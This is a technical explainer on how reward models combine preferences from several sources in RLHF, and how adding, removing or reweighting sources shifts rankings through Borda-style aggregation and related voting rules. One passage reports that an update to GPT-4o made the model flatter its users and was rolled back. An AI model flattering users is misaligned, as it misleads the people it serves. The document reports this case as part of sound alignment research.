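# Consistency of learned reward when objectives are added, removed or reweighted

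## How one reward is learned from several sources

To steer a language model, developers collect judgments about its responses, use them to fit a reward model (a second network that gives each response a single score), and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback need not come from humans.

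The judgments rarely come from one source, which here means anything that supplies them, whether an annotator, a group, a principle or a scoring model. OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), drew on about 40 contractors, and any two of them agreed on which response was better about 73 per cent of the time. Written principles can also be sources. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe Constitutional AI as a method in which a language model reads a prompt, some principles and two responses, and the probability with which it picks each response becomes a training example for the reward model. An objective is the quality that a source's judgments express, such as helpfulness or brevity.

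### Three sources, three responses

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Response x is a long, careful set of steps. Response y is two sentences about using a plunger. Response z is also two sentences, and recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. Three sources judge the responses many times over, with these results:

| Source | Prefers x to y | Prefers z to y |
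|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80% | 75% |
| Brevity | 33% | 50% |
| Safety | 50% | 10% |

The safety source rates x and y equally, since both are harmless, and rates z much lower. If the developer removes this source, z should rise, because only the safety source counted seriously against it. The removal can also change how x and y stand relative to each other, even though the safety source rated them equally. Whether this happens depends on how the developer combined the three sources, and some very ordinary methods cause it.

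### From preferences to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to a paper by Zermelo in 1929. It gives each response a reward r and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

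The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The reward gap, r(x) − r(y), equals the log-odds that x is preferred to y. The helpfulness source prefers x to y 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, so the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A rate of 50 per cent gives a gap of zero, 90 per cent gives 2.20, and 99 per cent gives 4.60. The gap grows faster as the rate nears 100 per cent, so going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes a larger increase in the gap than going from 50 to 90.

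To find the rewards, the developer minimises a loss. Each comparison contributes

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

which is small when the reward model confidently predicted the winner and large when it confidently predicted the loser. Take ten comparisons in which x wins eight. With a gap of zero the average loss is 0.69. At 1.39 it falls to 0.50, its minimum. Push the gap up to 3 and the loss climbs back to 0.65, because the two dissenting verdicts now cost a great deal. So disagreement in the data holds the gap down, which matters once the disagreement comes from different sources and is not simply noise.

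Only differences appear in the loss. Add 100 to every reward and nothing changes. The developer can even add a different constant for each prompt, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two rewards related in this way predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Somebody has to fix the zero by convention: statisticians often make the rewards sum to zero or set one item's reward to zero, while the InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. With y at zero, the running case looks like this (sums rounded after adding):

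| Source | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.39 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Brevity | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 | −2.20 |
| Sum of all three | 0.69 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Sum without safety | 0.69 | 0 | 1.10 |

The model also restricts which preference rates can occur together. Three responses have three pairwise preference rates but only two independent reward gaps, so once the helpfulness source has judged x against y and z against y, the model implies that it prefers x to z 57 per cent of the time. Real judges may not fit this pattern, and a mixture of judges usually won't, even if each judge fits it perfectly. For this reason, Fang and colleagues describe extensions that give each population its own set of rewards. The usual practice is still to fit one reward to everybody's comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues call this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation",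 and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify its implicit rule as a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method.

### From rewards to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and in this role researchers call it a policy, written π. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, and looks for the policy that maximises

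average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads as updating a prior belief on evidence:

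π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

The new probability is the old one times the exponential of the scaled reward, with a common factor to make everything sum to one. (Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity, so their large β means weak restraint.) Divide the formula for x by the formula for y and the common factor cancels, along with any constant in the reward:

π(x) / π(y) = π_ref(x) / π_ref(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y)) / β)

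So training acts on the reward gap. Suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives the three drain responses equal probability, and the reward is the sum of all three sources. The trained policy then gives x 60 per cent, y 30 per cent and z 10 per cent. Without the safety source, it gives them 33, 17 and 50 per cent. The dangerous answer, z, goes from rarest to most common, but x is still exactly twice as likely as y.

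A smaller β magnifies the effect of differences in reward. At β = 0.1, the same gap of 0.69 makes x 1,024 times as likely as y, so a shift in the reward that looks trivial in a table can be very visible in behaviour. The formula describes the optimum, which an actual training run only approaches.

### Where the sources can meet

The sum in the table is one way to combine sources. A developer can combine them at four points in the process, and some points make the combination harder to undo than others.

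The earliest stage at which sources can be combined is the labels. The developer puts all comparisons into one dataset and fits a single reward, as the InstructGPT team did with its contractors' comparisons. A variant first takes a majority vote on each pair and discards how the votes were divided. Either way, the reward model is trained without information about which source made each judgment, and removing the safety source means changing the dataset, refitting the reward and retraining the policy.

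A developer can fit a separate reward for each objective and add the rewards up with weights, which *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes as the typical approach to aligning a model with several objectives. This keeps the sources apart until the rewards are combined, so the developer can withdraw a source by deleting its term from the sum, though the policy still needs retraining. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, gives a reason for keeping rewards separate: helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one reward model to do well on both.

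Reward models described as separate can still share training data. Meta's team trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, some of it from the safety set. The safety reward model got about a tenth of its data from helpfulness comparisons. Removing the safety annotators' data from that system would therefore change the helpfulness score too.

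*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes using a single reward model to score each response to a general query, instead of summing several rewards. Each training query belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only the matching reward model scores the response. The drain question would have to go into one set, and no weight would set how much danger to accept for a given amount of help on that question.

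Developers can also combine sources later, in the training signal. Many reinforcement learning algorithms transform the reward before using it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular one, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards to measure how far each response is above or below the group's average. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that if the developer adds the rewards before rescaling, a source can lose its effect on the signal. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, one of which fails both tests. If the other response passes one test, the rescaled signals are +0.71 and −0.71. If it passes both, the signals are the same, so the second source has added nothing in that group. Rescaling each reward separately before adding gives ±1.41 when the response passes both tests.

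The last option is to train one policy per objective and blend the policies, so that removing an objective only requires a new blend. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes two such methods: Rewarded Soup averages the parameters of the trained networks, and MOD mixes their probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Both need only one training run per objective. Training a new policy for every set of weights would take one run per set, and users might want far more sets than there are objectives.

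### Four kinds of change

Removing a source is one of four changes a developer might make. Adding a source is in principle the reverse, but timing can matter. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 15 objectives one after another in a single training run, so each new objective is applied to a policy that the earlier ones have already shaped.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not show how much the new signal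 did alone.

Reweighting keeps the same sources but changes how much each counts. The weight a developer sets may differ from the effective weight, which is how much the objective actually influences training. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the policy often pursues that one regardless of the weights.

Splitting a source can change its weight even when nobody's judgment has changed. A developer might replace the safety source with two, one for toxic fumes and one for burns, or divide a group of annotators into two halves. If every source gets equal weight, the split source now counts double.

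### What should survive

Changing the sources is meant to change some features of the reward, but it is hard to say which features should stay the same. There are three candidates, and we can use the drain case to distinguish them if each source starts with a weight of one third, so that x leads y by 0.23.

Consistency could refer to any of three properties of the combined reward. The first two are the ranking, which is the order in which it places responses, and the reward gaps, which are the differences between their scores. The third is the trade-off rate, which is how much of one objective can be lost for each unit gained in another without changing the combined reward. In a weighted sum, the trade-off rate between helpfulness and brevity is the ratio of their weights, so with equal weights a one-unit gain in helpfulness offsets a one-unit loss in brevity.

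A developer could remove safety in any of three ways. The first is to delete the term and leave the other weights at a third, which changes nothing about how x and y compare. The second is to rescale the remaining weights to a half each so that they still sum to one. This keeps the ranking of x and y and the trade-off rate, but the gap grows to 0.35, and the policy will favour x more strongly, just as if β had fallen by a third. The third is to add all of safety's weight to helpfulness. Response x still beats y, but a unit of helpfulness now offsets two units of brevity. The ranking of x and y doesn't reveal this change, but another comparison would. A response that gains one unit of helpfulness and loses one and a half of brevity used to lose and now wins.

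*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any transformation of the reward that preserves their order will do. This is true if the developer samples several responses and keeps the best one, but not for the penalised training described above.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one response beats a reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. With the raw Bradley–Terry reward and β at 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by 10. With a transformed reward that keeps the same ranking but flattens out at high scores, it multiplies them by 1.01. The size of the gaps between rewards also matters when sources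 are combined, because stretching one source's rewards before adding them changes how often that source determines which response scores higher.

Changing the objectives is more awkward with a pooled reward, which has no separate terms to delete. If the three sources' comparisons of x and y are mixed in equal numbers, x wins 54 per cent of them. If the safety source is removed, x wins 57 per cent, and the gap in a reward fitted to that pair alone grows from 0.18 to 0.27, even though the safety comparisons were evenly split. This is close to the stretch that the second developer produced by rescaling the weights, and a uniform stretch would be fairly harmless. But the two are close only because these win rates are near 50 per cent, where log-odds rise almost linearly. Further from 50 per cent, the relationship is less linear, so different pairs stretch by different amounts and the trade-off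 rate between helpfulness and brevity changes too.

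## Why pooling comparisons makes each source's influence depend on the others

Pooling did little harm in the drain case, where the mixed win rates were close to 50 per cent and all three sources had judged the same pair equally often. Real datasets rarely meet either condition, so adding or removing a source can change how much the others count. This happens because a pooled reward averages the sources' probabilities instead of their rewards, because sources tend to judge different pairs, and because a new source often adds new responses.

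### Averaging probabilities instead of rewards

Suppose three sources compare x and y equally often. One strongly prefers x, with a reward gap of +4, and the other two prefer y, with gaps of −1.5 each. The gaps add up to +1, so a developer who fits a separate reward to each source and sums them will rank x first.

A pooled reward has only the mixed verdicts to go on. With a gap of +4, x wins 98.2 per cent of a source's comparisons, and with a gap of −1.5 it wins 18.2 per cent. Overall, x wins

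(0.982 + 0.182 + 0.182) / 3 = 0.449

The log-odds of 0.449 is −0.20, so y ranks first.

The fitting worked correctly. As *Differential Voting* (2026) points out, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on a single pair recovers the direction in which most verdicts went, and 55 per cent of these went to y. But the fit barely reflects the strength of the enthusiastic source's preference, because that source already picks x 98 per cent of the time and cannot go above 100. If its gap rose from 4 to 40, the pooled gap would move only from −0.20 to −0.18.

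A little calculus shows how much each source can move the result. Write g for a source's reward gap, p = σ(g) for its win rate, w for its share of the comparisons and p̄ for the pooled win rate. Then

change in pooled gap per unit change in g = w × p(1 − p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

In a weighted sum of separate rewards, an extra unit of preference from a source would count for w. When comparisons are pooled, the numerator is largest for an undecided source and shrinks as the source becomes sure. In the example it is 0.024 for the enthusiast and 0.20 for each opponent, so an extra unit of preference counts about eight times as much when it comes from an opponent.

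The other sources affect a source's influence through the denominator, since p̄ depends on all of them. On a single pair, every source has the same denominator, so adding a source doesn't change the relative influence of the existing ones there. But the denominator differs between pairs, and a new source changes it by different amounts. This changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, even if the new source has no preference on any of them.

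Suppose the better response wins 98 per cent of the comparisons in an existing dataset on one prompt and 60 per cent on another. The reward gaps are 3.89 and 0.41, a ratio of 9.6. A new source then supplies as many comparisons as the existing dataset, and picks each response half the time on every prompt. The source could be a team hired to spot toxic advice, whose labelling software makes them pick a winner, so they choose at random between harmless responses. The preference rates fall to 74 and 55 per cent, the gaps to 1.05 and 0.20, and their ratio to 5.2.

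The responses keep their order, but one reward gap has shrunk by 73 per cent and the other by half, so multiplying the whole reward by a constant can't restore both. A factor of 3.7 returns the first prompt to 98 per cent but puts the second at 68 per cent instead of the original 60. With separate rewards, the new source would have added a gap of zero on both prompts and changed nothing. Letting annotators abstain and discarding those pairs also avoids the problem in this extreme case, but a source that is nearly indifferent and still votes will dilute the others.

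A developer can't recover the separate gaps from the pooled data. Three sources that each had a gap of −0.20 would also produce a win rate of 0.449, but their gaps would add up to −0.61 instead of +1. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever the curve from reward gaps to probabilities is not a straight line, even with one prompt and two responses. More comparisons of the same kind don't resolve it, so the developer needs to know which verdicts came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report results showing that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator can reveal the mix of opinions in the population.

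Pooling can hide a compromise too. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, imagine a population in which half the people value options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. All three options tie when the comparisons are pooled. They also tie when the two groups' rewards are added, so a developer who wants the highest total loses nothing by pooling. But B is the only option that gives everybody something, and a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group can see this only if the two groups' rewards are kept separate.

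### Sources that judge different pairs

So far every source has judged everything. In practice a safety team mostly sees risky answers, a coding team mostly sees code, and so on. In this invented example, two sources compare x and y with a common alternative z, and neither compares x with y directly:

| | x beats z | y beats z |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Source B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
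| Pooled | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

Sources A and B both rank x above y. With z fixed at zero, A's rewards are 2.20 for x and 1.39 for y, and B's are −0.85 and −1.39. The pooled fit gives −0.60 for x and +1.07 for y, which puts y ahead by 1.67, a bigger lead than either source gave x. This happens because B, which ranks both responses below z, supplied most of the judgments about x, while A, which ranks both above z, supplied most of the judgments about y. Removing either source puts x back above y.

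Collecting a thousand times as much data in the same proportions would give the same answer. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Simpson's Paradox*, Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) define it as a clear preference in both of two groups that disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They also show that the paradox can come and go indefinitely as data accumulate. If a developer keeps adding comparisons to a pooled dataset, x and y could therefore swap places repeatedly even if nobody's preferences change.

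Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay warn that the separate figures are not always the right ones to act on, because the right choice depends on the question being asked. Here, though, the groups are the sources whose views the developer set out to combine, and it is hard to think of a question about those views that "y, by a wide margin" would answer correctly.

A recent theorem describes what a Bradley–Terry fit recovers from uneven data in general. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

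the average, over compared pairs, of KL(preference rate in the data ‖ preference rate in the model)

The average loss weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If some set of rewards reproduces every preference rate exactly, minimising the loss recovers those rates for the pairs that occur, and the frequency of each pair affects only how precisely the rates are estimated. If no set of rewards does, minimising the loss gives a compromise that the most common pairs influence most.

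The table above is an example of the benign case. It has two preference rates and two independent reward gaps, so the fit reproduces the pooled rates exactly. The problem arose before the fit, when pooling mixed A's and B's verdicts in different proportions in the two rates.

When pooled preference rates conflict, how often each pair is compared separately distorts the learned rewards. Suppose three sources rank three responses, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each source is consistent, but together they prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each by two to one. If all three pairs are equally common, the fit gives all three responses the same reward. If the pair x and y is ten times as common as each of the others, the reward for x is 0.59 higher than the reward for y. Balancing the sources perfectly within every pair would not prevent this.

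Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic comparisons, generated from preferences that no set of rewards could reproduce. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the learned rewards and the predicted compromise fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The learned preference rates were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

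They also prove that the error depends on a measure they call connectivity, which is how well the compared pairs determine the differences in reward that matter when the model is used. If each response's score is a separate parameter, connectivity equals a standard quantity in graph theory that is zero when the responses split into groups with no comparisons between them. Removing a source can cause such a split. If the safety team was the only one to compare long answers with short ones, deleting its data separates the two groups, and the remaining comparisons don't determine how a long answer should score against a short one.

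There is less evidence from real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Two of the training datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, contain many safety comparisons and had low connectivity to the test data. Models trained on them reached accuracies of 74 and 75 per cent. SHP had the highest connectivity, and its model reached 78 per cent. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82 per cent, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger reward gaps. These results fit the theory, but the datasets differ in much besides coverage, and UltraFeedback supplied both training and test data.

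### Giving each party an equal say

Zhong and colleagues propose a remedy for datasets that record which party made each comparison, where a party is a person or group with stable preferences. For every pair of responses they compute each party's margin,

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses)

and then average the margins with equal weight for each party. Margins run from −1 to +1, and the number of comparisons cancels out. In the table above, x has margins of +0.8 and −0.4 against z, which average +0.2. Response y has +0.6 and −0.6, which average zero, so x is back above y.

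A cruder method divides each source's total loss by its total number of comparisons, then fits one reward to the combined loss. This gives every source the same weight overall, but not necessarily on each pair. Both sources in the table made 110 comparisons, so the method changes nothing and y still ranks first.

To test their method, Zhong and colleagues simulated two parties and three responses. One party favours the first response over the second by 0.9 units of reward. The other favours the second by 0.8 units and supplies twice as many comparisons. The first response narrowly wins if the parties are weighted equally, but the second wins if every comparison has the same weight. Over 500 runs at each dataset size, the normalised method's shortfall shrank towards zero as data accumulated, while the pooled method's levelled off.

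This result confirms the arithmetic but is little guide to how serious the problem is. The two parties were almost evenly matched, so choosing the wrong response lost only 0.021 on a scale from −1 to +1. Each party also spread its comparisons evenly over the three pairs, so the simulation tests sources of unequal size but not sources that concentrate on different pairs.

A second simulation had 24 parties in three camps. This time Zhong and colleagues included the crude method, and it did badly because equalising the parties' weights did not make up for having only one reward to represent three camps. They scored the methods by the geometric mean of what each party received, which favoured their own method because it was designed to maximise that mean. But their method also beat ordinary pooling on the plain average, so the choice of metric can't explain the whole difference.

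Normalising each pair has its own drawbacks. A margin based on ten comparisons counts as much as one based on a hundred, and if a source never judged a pair, the formula sets its margin to zero, as if the source were indifferent. If source B had never compared y with z, for example, its −0.6 would become zero, y's average would rise to +0.3, and y would overtake x again.

Zhong and colleagues guard against this by subtracting a penalty that depends on whichever party has judged the pair least. With two parties, three responses and 95 per cent confidence, the penalty is about 1.2 when that party has made ten comparisons, which is more than the largest possible margin, and 0.38 when it has made a hundred. This is workable for a short list of responses that every party judges many times, but language models produce open-ended text in which the same pair hardly ever recurs. Zhong and colleagues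 leave methods on that scale to future work.

Even with plentiful data, the averaged margin is still an average of probabilities. In the case with gaps of +4, −1.5 and −1.5, y won even though the three sources already had equal weight on the pair.

### New responses and the Borda score

Now suppose every source judges every pair in the same proportions. A source can still affect the others through the responses it brings.

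The reason is a theorem about which ranking a pooled fit produces. It assumes that the reward model can give each response any score at all, and that the developer draws both members of each pair independently from the same distribution, in which response b has probability q(b). Let P(a, b) be the pooled probability that a is preferred to b, counting a response against itself as one half. The Borda score of a is then

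B(a) = Σ q(b) P(a, b), summed over all responses b

which is the probability that a is preferred to a randomly drawn comparison response. The theorem states that the fitted rewards rank responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

The proof is short. Differentiating the expected loss with respect to the reward of a gives

q(a) × Σ q(b) [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b)]

At the minimum this is zero, so

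B(a) = Σ q(b) σ(r(a) − r(b))

The Borda score of a response a is B(a) = f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ q(b) σ(t − r(b)). The function f increases with t and is the same for every response, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated this old result for RLHF in 2024 in terms of "hidden context", which is anything that affected an annotator's judgment but is missing from the data. The identity of the source becomes hidden context when a developer discards it. The fit then resolves disagreements between sources by Borda count, even if nobody chose that rule.

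When all sources judge the same mix of pairs, the pooled Borda score is the weighted average of the sources' own scores. A source that is indifferent everywhere then contributes a score of one half for every response, so it cannot change their order, although it still shrinks the gaps between rewards unevenly. If two groups of sources both rank x above y, the combined group does too. This is an instance of merging consistency, which *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) treats as the principle underlying the Borda rule. The reversal between sources A and B was possible only because they had judged the pairs in different proportions.

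The weak point is q, the distribution of comparison responses. In the blocked drain example, now with new invented figures, 70 per cent of annotators want a full answer and rank the long instructions x first, the plunger y second and the toxic mixture z third. The other 30 per cent prefer any short answer to any long one, and rank them y, z, x.

If the dataset contains only x and y, x wins 70 per cent of the comparisons and its learned reward is 0.85 higher than y's. If z is added and all pairs are equally common, x still wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, and y wins 65 per cent because everyone prefers y to z. The lead of x over y shrinks to 0.16.

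Next, a new safety team decides the dataset needs more dangerous examples and contributes z′, a slight rewording of z. The same annotators judge it exactly as they judged z. Response x still wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, but y now wins 77 per cent. The fitted reward therefore puts y ahead by 0.27, even though 70 per cent of the annotators still prefer x to y and the safety team hasn't expressed a view on either.

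Halpern and colleagues explain that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. Here x wins all its contests both before and after z′ is added, so it would have stayed in first place. However, a 51 per cent majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote.

### Near-duplicate responses

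Mixtures like the reworded one often arise by accident. Developers usually sample candidate responses from a language model, which tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer in the dataset depends on the sampling and filtering, and has little to do with people's preferences.

Procaccia and colleagues proposed a formal requirement, described by Halpern and colleagues, that would rule this out. It assumes some measure of distance between responses. For any tolerance δ, however small, there must be a distance ε such that, when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two receive rewards within δ of each other and no existing response's reward changes by more than δ. Procaccia and colleagues use the link to the Borda count to prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting fails this requirement.

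Their repair gives each candidate response in the dataset a weight equal to the chance that it is the nearest candidate to a point picked at random from the space of possible responses. The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses and adds a small penalty on large rewards. In the drain example, if x, y and z each start with a weight of one third, adding the copy z′ leaves z and z′ with a sixth each, so together they count as much as z did alone. Ignoring the small penalty, x again leads y by 0.16.

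Procaccia and colleagues prove that this loss meets the requirement if preference rates change only gradually as responses change. The guarantee therefore depends on the distance measure, which somebody has to choose. "Mix these two products" and "never mix these two products" differ by one word. If the measure puts them close together, annotators' preferences will change sharply over a small distance and the guarantee will no longer hold. If the two sentences also share a weight, each will count for less than it should. Halpern and colleagues say the burden moves from detecting duplicates to specifying when two responses count as close.

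The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time and assumes that each response's score can be set independently. In practice, a reward model is a single network whose parameters tie all the scores together. This restriction can violate even unanimity, the requirement that one response score higher than another if every source prefers it.

The weights also don't help when a new source differs from the existing ones. The toxic mixture was not a copy of anything in the dataset when it was first added, and adding it cut the lead of x from 0.85 to 0.16. The weighted loss would have produced the same drop.

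## Consistency properties for adding, removing and reweighting sources

Voting theory has exact definitions for most of the failures in the last section, and theorems about which of them a developer can avoid at the same time. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues for applying these definitions to reward learning because annotators often disagree over values, in which case a statistical fit has no single truth to recover.

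In what follows, each source ranks the responses and has a weight. A rule turns the rankings into an overall ranking, a single winner or a set of probabilities. The margin of x over y is the weight of the sources that prefer x minus the weight of those that prefer y. Four rules matter most for learned rewards:

- The Borda count gives a response one point for every response that a source ranks below it, and half a point for a tie.
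- Copeland's rule gives a response one point for every other response that it beats by majority.
- Kemeny's rule returns the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgments, added up over all sources.
- A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities such that a response drawn from it has an expected margin of at least zero against every response.

Suppose seven annotators rank the three drain responses. Two rank them x, y, z, three y, z, x, and two z, x, y. Majorities prefer x to y (4–3), y to z (5–2) and z to x (5–2), so the majority preferences form a cycle. Four safety annotators then join, who rate x and y equally and put the toxic mixture z last.

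| Rule | Seven annotators | With the safety annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | y 8, z 7, x 6 | y 14, x 12, z 7 |
| Copeland | all tied on one win | x 2, y 1, z 0 |
| Kemeny | y, z, x | x, y, z |
| Maximal lottery | x 43%, y 43%, z 14% | x 100% |

### What each property requires

Unanimity, the least demanding property, requires a rule to rank x above y if every source prefers x to y. All four rules satisfy it. Under Borda, x gets at least one more point than y from each source. For Copeland, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that any majority that prefers y to a third response also prefers x to it, so x wins every contest that y wins and also beats y. Under Kemeny, a ranking with y above x would agree with more judgments if the two swapped places. A maximal lottery gives y a probability of zero.

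Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of x and y to depend only on the sources' judgments of those two. All four rules violate this condition. Suppose the original seven annotators learn that z is toxic and move it to the bottom without changing their order of x and y. Every rule now favours x, although Borda and Kemeny had put y ahead and the other two had treated x and y alike. Arrow's theorem implies that every non-dictatorial rule that turns rankings into rankings and respects unanimity violates the condition in some cases. Stanford's *Aggregation* describes a weaker condition that Borda does meet, which is that its choice between x and y can't reverse if every source keeps them in the same order with the same number of responses between them.

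Independence of unconcerned sources requires that, with the responses fixed, adding or removing a source that is indifferent between x and y does not change how the rule ranks them. The safety annotators are indifferent between x and y, and under Borda y leads x by two points both before and after they join. The other three rules change their ranking of x and y. The safety annotators reverse the majority for z over x, so x now beats every other response.

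Welfare economists call this property separability. Ge and colleagues use the same word for merging consistency, which voting theorists call reinforcement or consistency. The two properties are not equivalent, because Kemeny's rule satisfies merging consistency but fails the test in the table. Separability can also describe preferences instead of rules. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), for example, uses it to mean that the value of changing a model's answer to one prompt doesn't depend on its answers to other prompts.

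Merging consistency requires that if two groups of sources each yield the same result, their union yields it too. The result can be the whole ranking or only the winner. A rule can satisfy one version and fail the other, because two groups can agree on the winner but disagree about the rest of the ranking.

Merging consistency applies only when the groups already agree. Participation applies even when a source disagrees with everyone else. It requires that the source rank the outcome with its data included at least as high as the outcome without it. If participation fails, a safety team might get a safer model by withholding its data.

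Monotonic response to weight requires that increasing a source's weight never produces an outcome that is worse by that source's preferences. Participation is the special case in which a source joins, so its weight rises from zero to a positive value. Voting theorists use "monotonicity" for a different property. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), it means that moving a response up in someone's ranking can't reduce that response's probability.

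Several rules respond correctly to weight for the same reason. Each picks the outcome that maximises A + wB, where w is the source's weight, B measures how well the outcome suits that source, and A covers everybody else. Raising w cannot lead to an outcome with a smaller B, because that outcome would already have been the better choice at the smaller w. Under Borda, B is the number of points the source gives the winner, so Borda responds correctly to weight and also satisfies participation. Under Kemeny, B is the number of the source's judgments that the ranking respects. Extra weight can never reduce that number, but it can still give the source a worse winner.

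Splitting a source into two copies, each with half the weight, should not change the result. All four rules satisfy this property because they depend only on the total weight supporting each judgment. Rules that weight every source equally violate it.

Lastly, removing a source should give the same result as never having included it. This holds for any rule that uses only the current sources, but a developer can easily break it. In the last section, adding the safety team's response z′ moved y ahead of x. If the developer deletes the team's own judgments but leaves z′ and the other annotators' judgments of it in the dataset, y stays ahead. To remove the team completely, the developer must also delete everyone else's comparisons involving the responses the team added.

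### Why a copied objective counts twice

A developer might want a stronger property than invariance to splitting, namely that adding an exact copy of an existing objective at full weight changes nothing. This property conflicts with letting each source contribute independently.

In the original drain case, helpfulness favours x over y by 1.39 and brevity favours y by 0.69, so x leads by 0.69 when each has a weight of one. If the developer adds a second reward model that judges brevity in exactly the same way, the lead falls to zero. To prevent this, the second model would have to contribute zero when the first is present and −0.69 when it is absent, so a source's contribution would depend on which other sources were there. If contributions are fixed instead, adding a duplicate never changes the lead only if every source contributes zero.

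A rule that ignores copies also ignores how many sources favor each objective, so a thousand identical helpfulness sources against one brevity source would give the same result as one against one. This violates continuity, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) explains as the idea that overwhelmingly large groups should decide the outcome and tiny ones should at most break ties.

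Halving the weights of both copies solves the problem if somebody notices the copy. The problem is harder to solve if the sources are anonymous accounts. Conitzer and colleagues mention false-name-proofness, the property that nobody can gain by taking part several times under different names. They point out that it matters for online voting but not for a show of hands at a meeting. Reward models raise a further difficulty because objectives such as brevity and clarity may overlap heavily without being copies.

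### Rules that add up points

Two theorems from the 1970s, one by Smith and one by Young, identify the rules that satisfy merging consistency. They concern positional scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a source's ranking. Examples include Borda and plurality; plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other place.

Young's version has four premises. The rule must treat all sources alike, treat all responses alike, and satisfy continuity. If two groups' sets of winners overlap, the combined group's winners must be exactly the responses in the overlap. A rule meets these premises if and only if it is a scoring rule.

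The proof is geometric. If all sources count alike, a dataset reduces to a list of counts, one for each possible ranking, and this list is a point in space. By merging consistency, if x wins at two points, it also wins at their sum and everywhere on the line between them. The region where x wins is therefore convex (it has no dents). Convex regions that fill a space and overlap only at their edges must have flat boundaries, and a flat boundary is given by a linear equation in the counts. This is equivalent to each source giving x a fixed score that depends on the source's ranking. Because the rule treats responses alike, the score can depend only on x's place in the ranking. Continuity excludes rules that break ties with a second set of scores.

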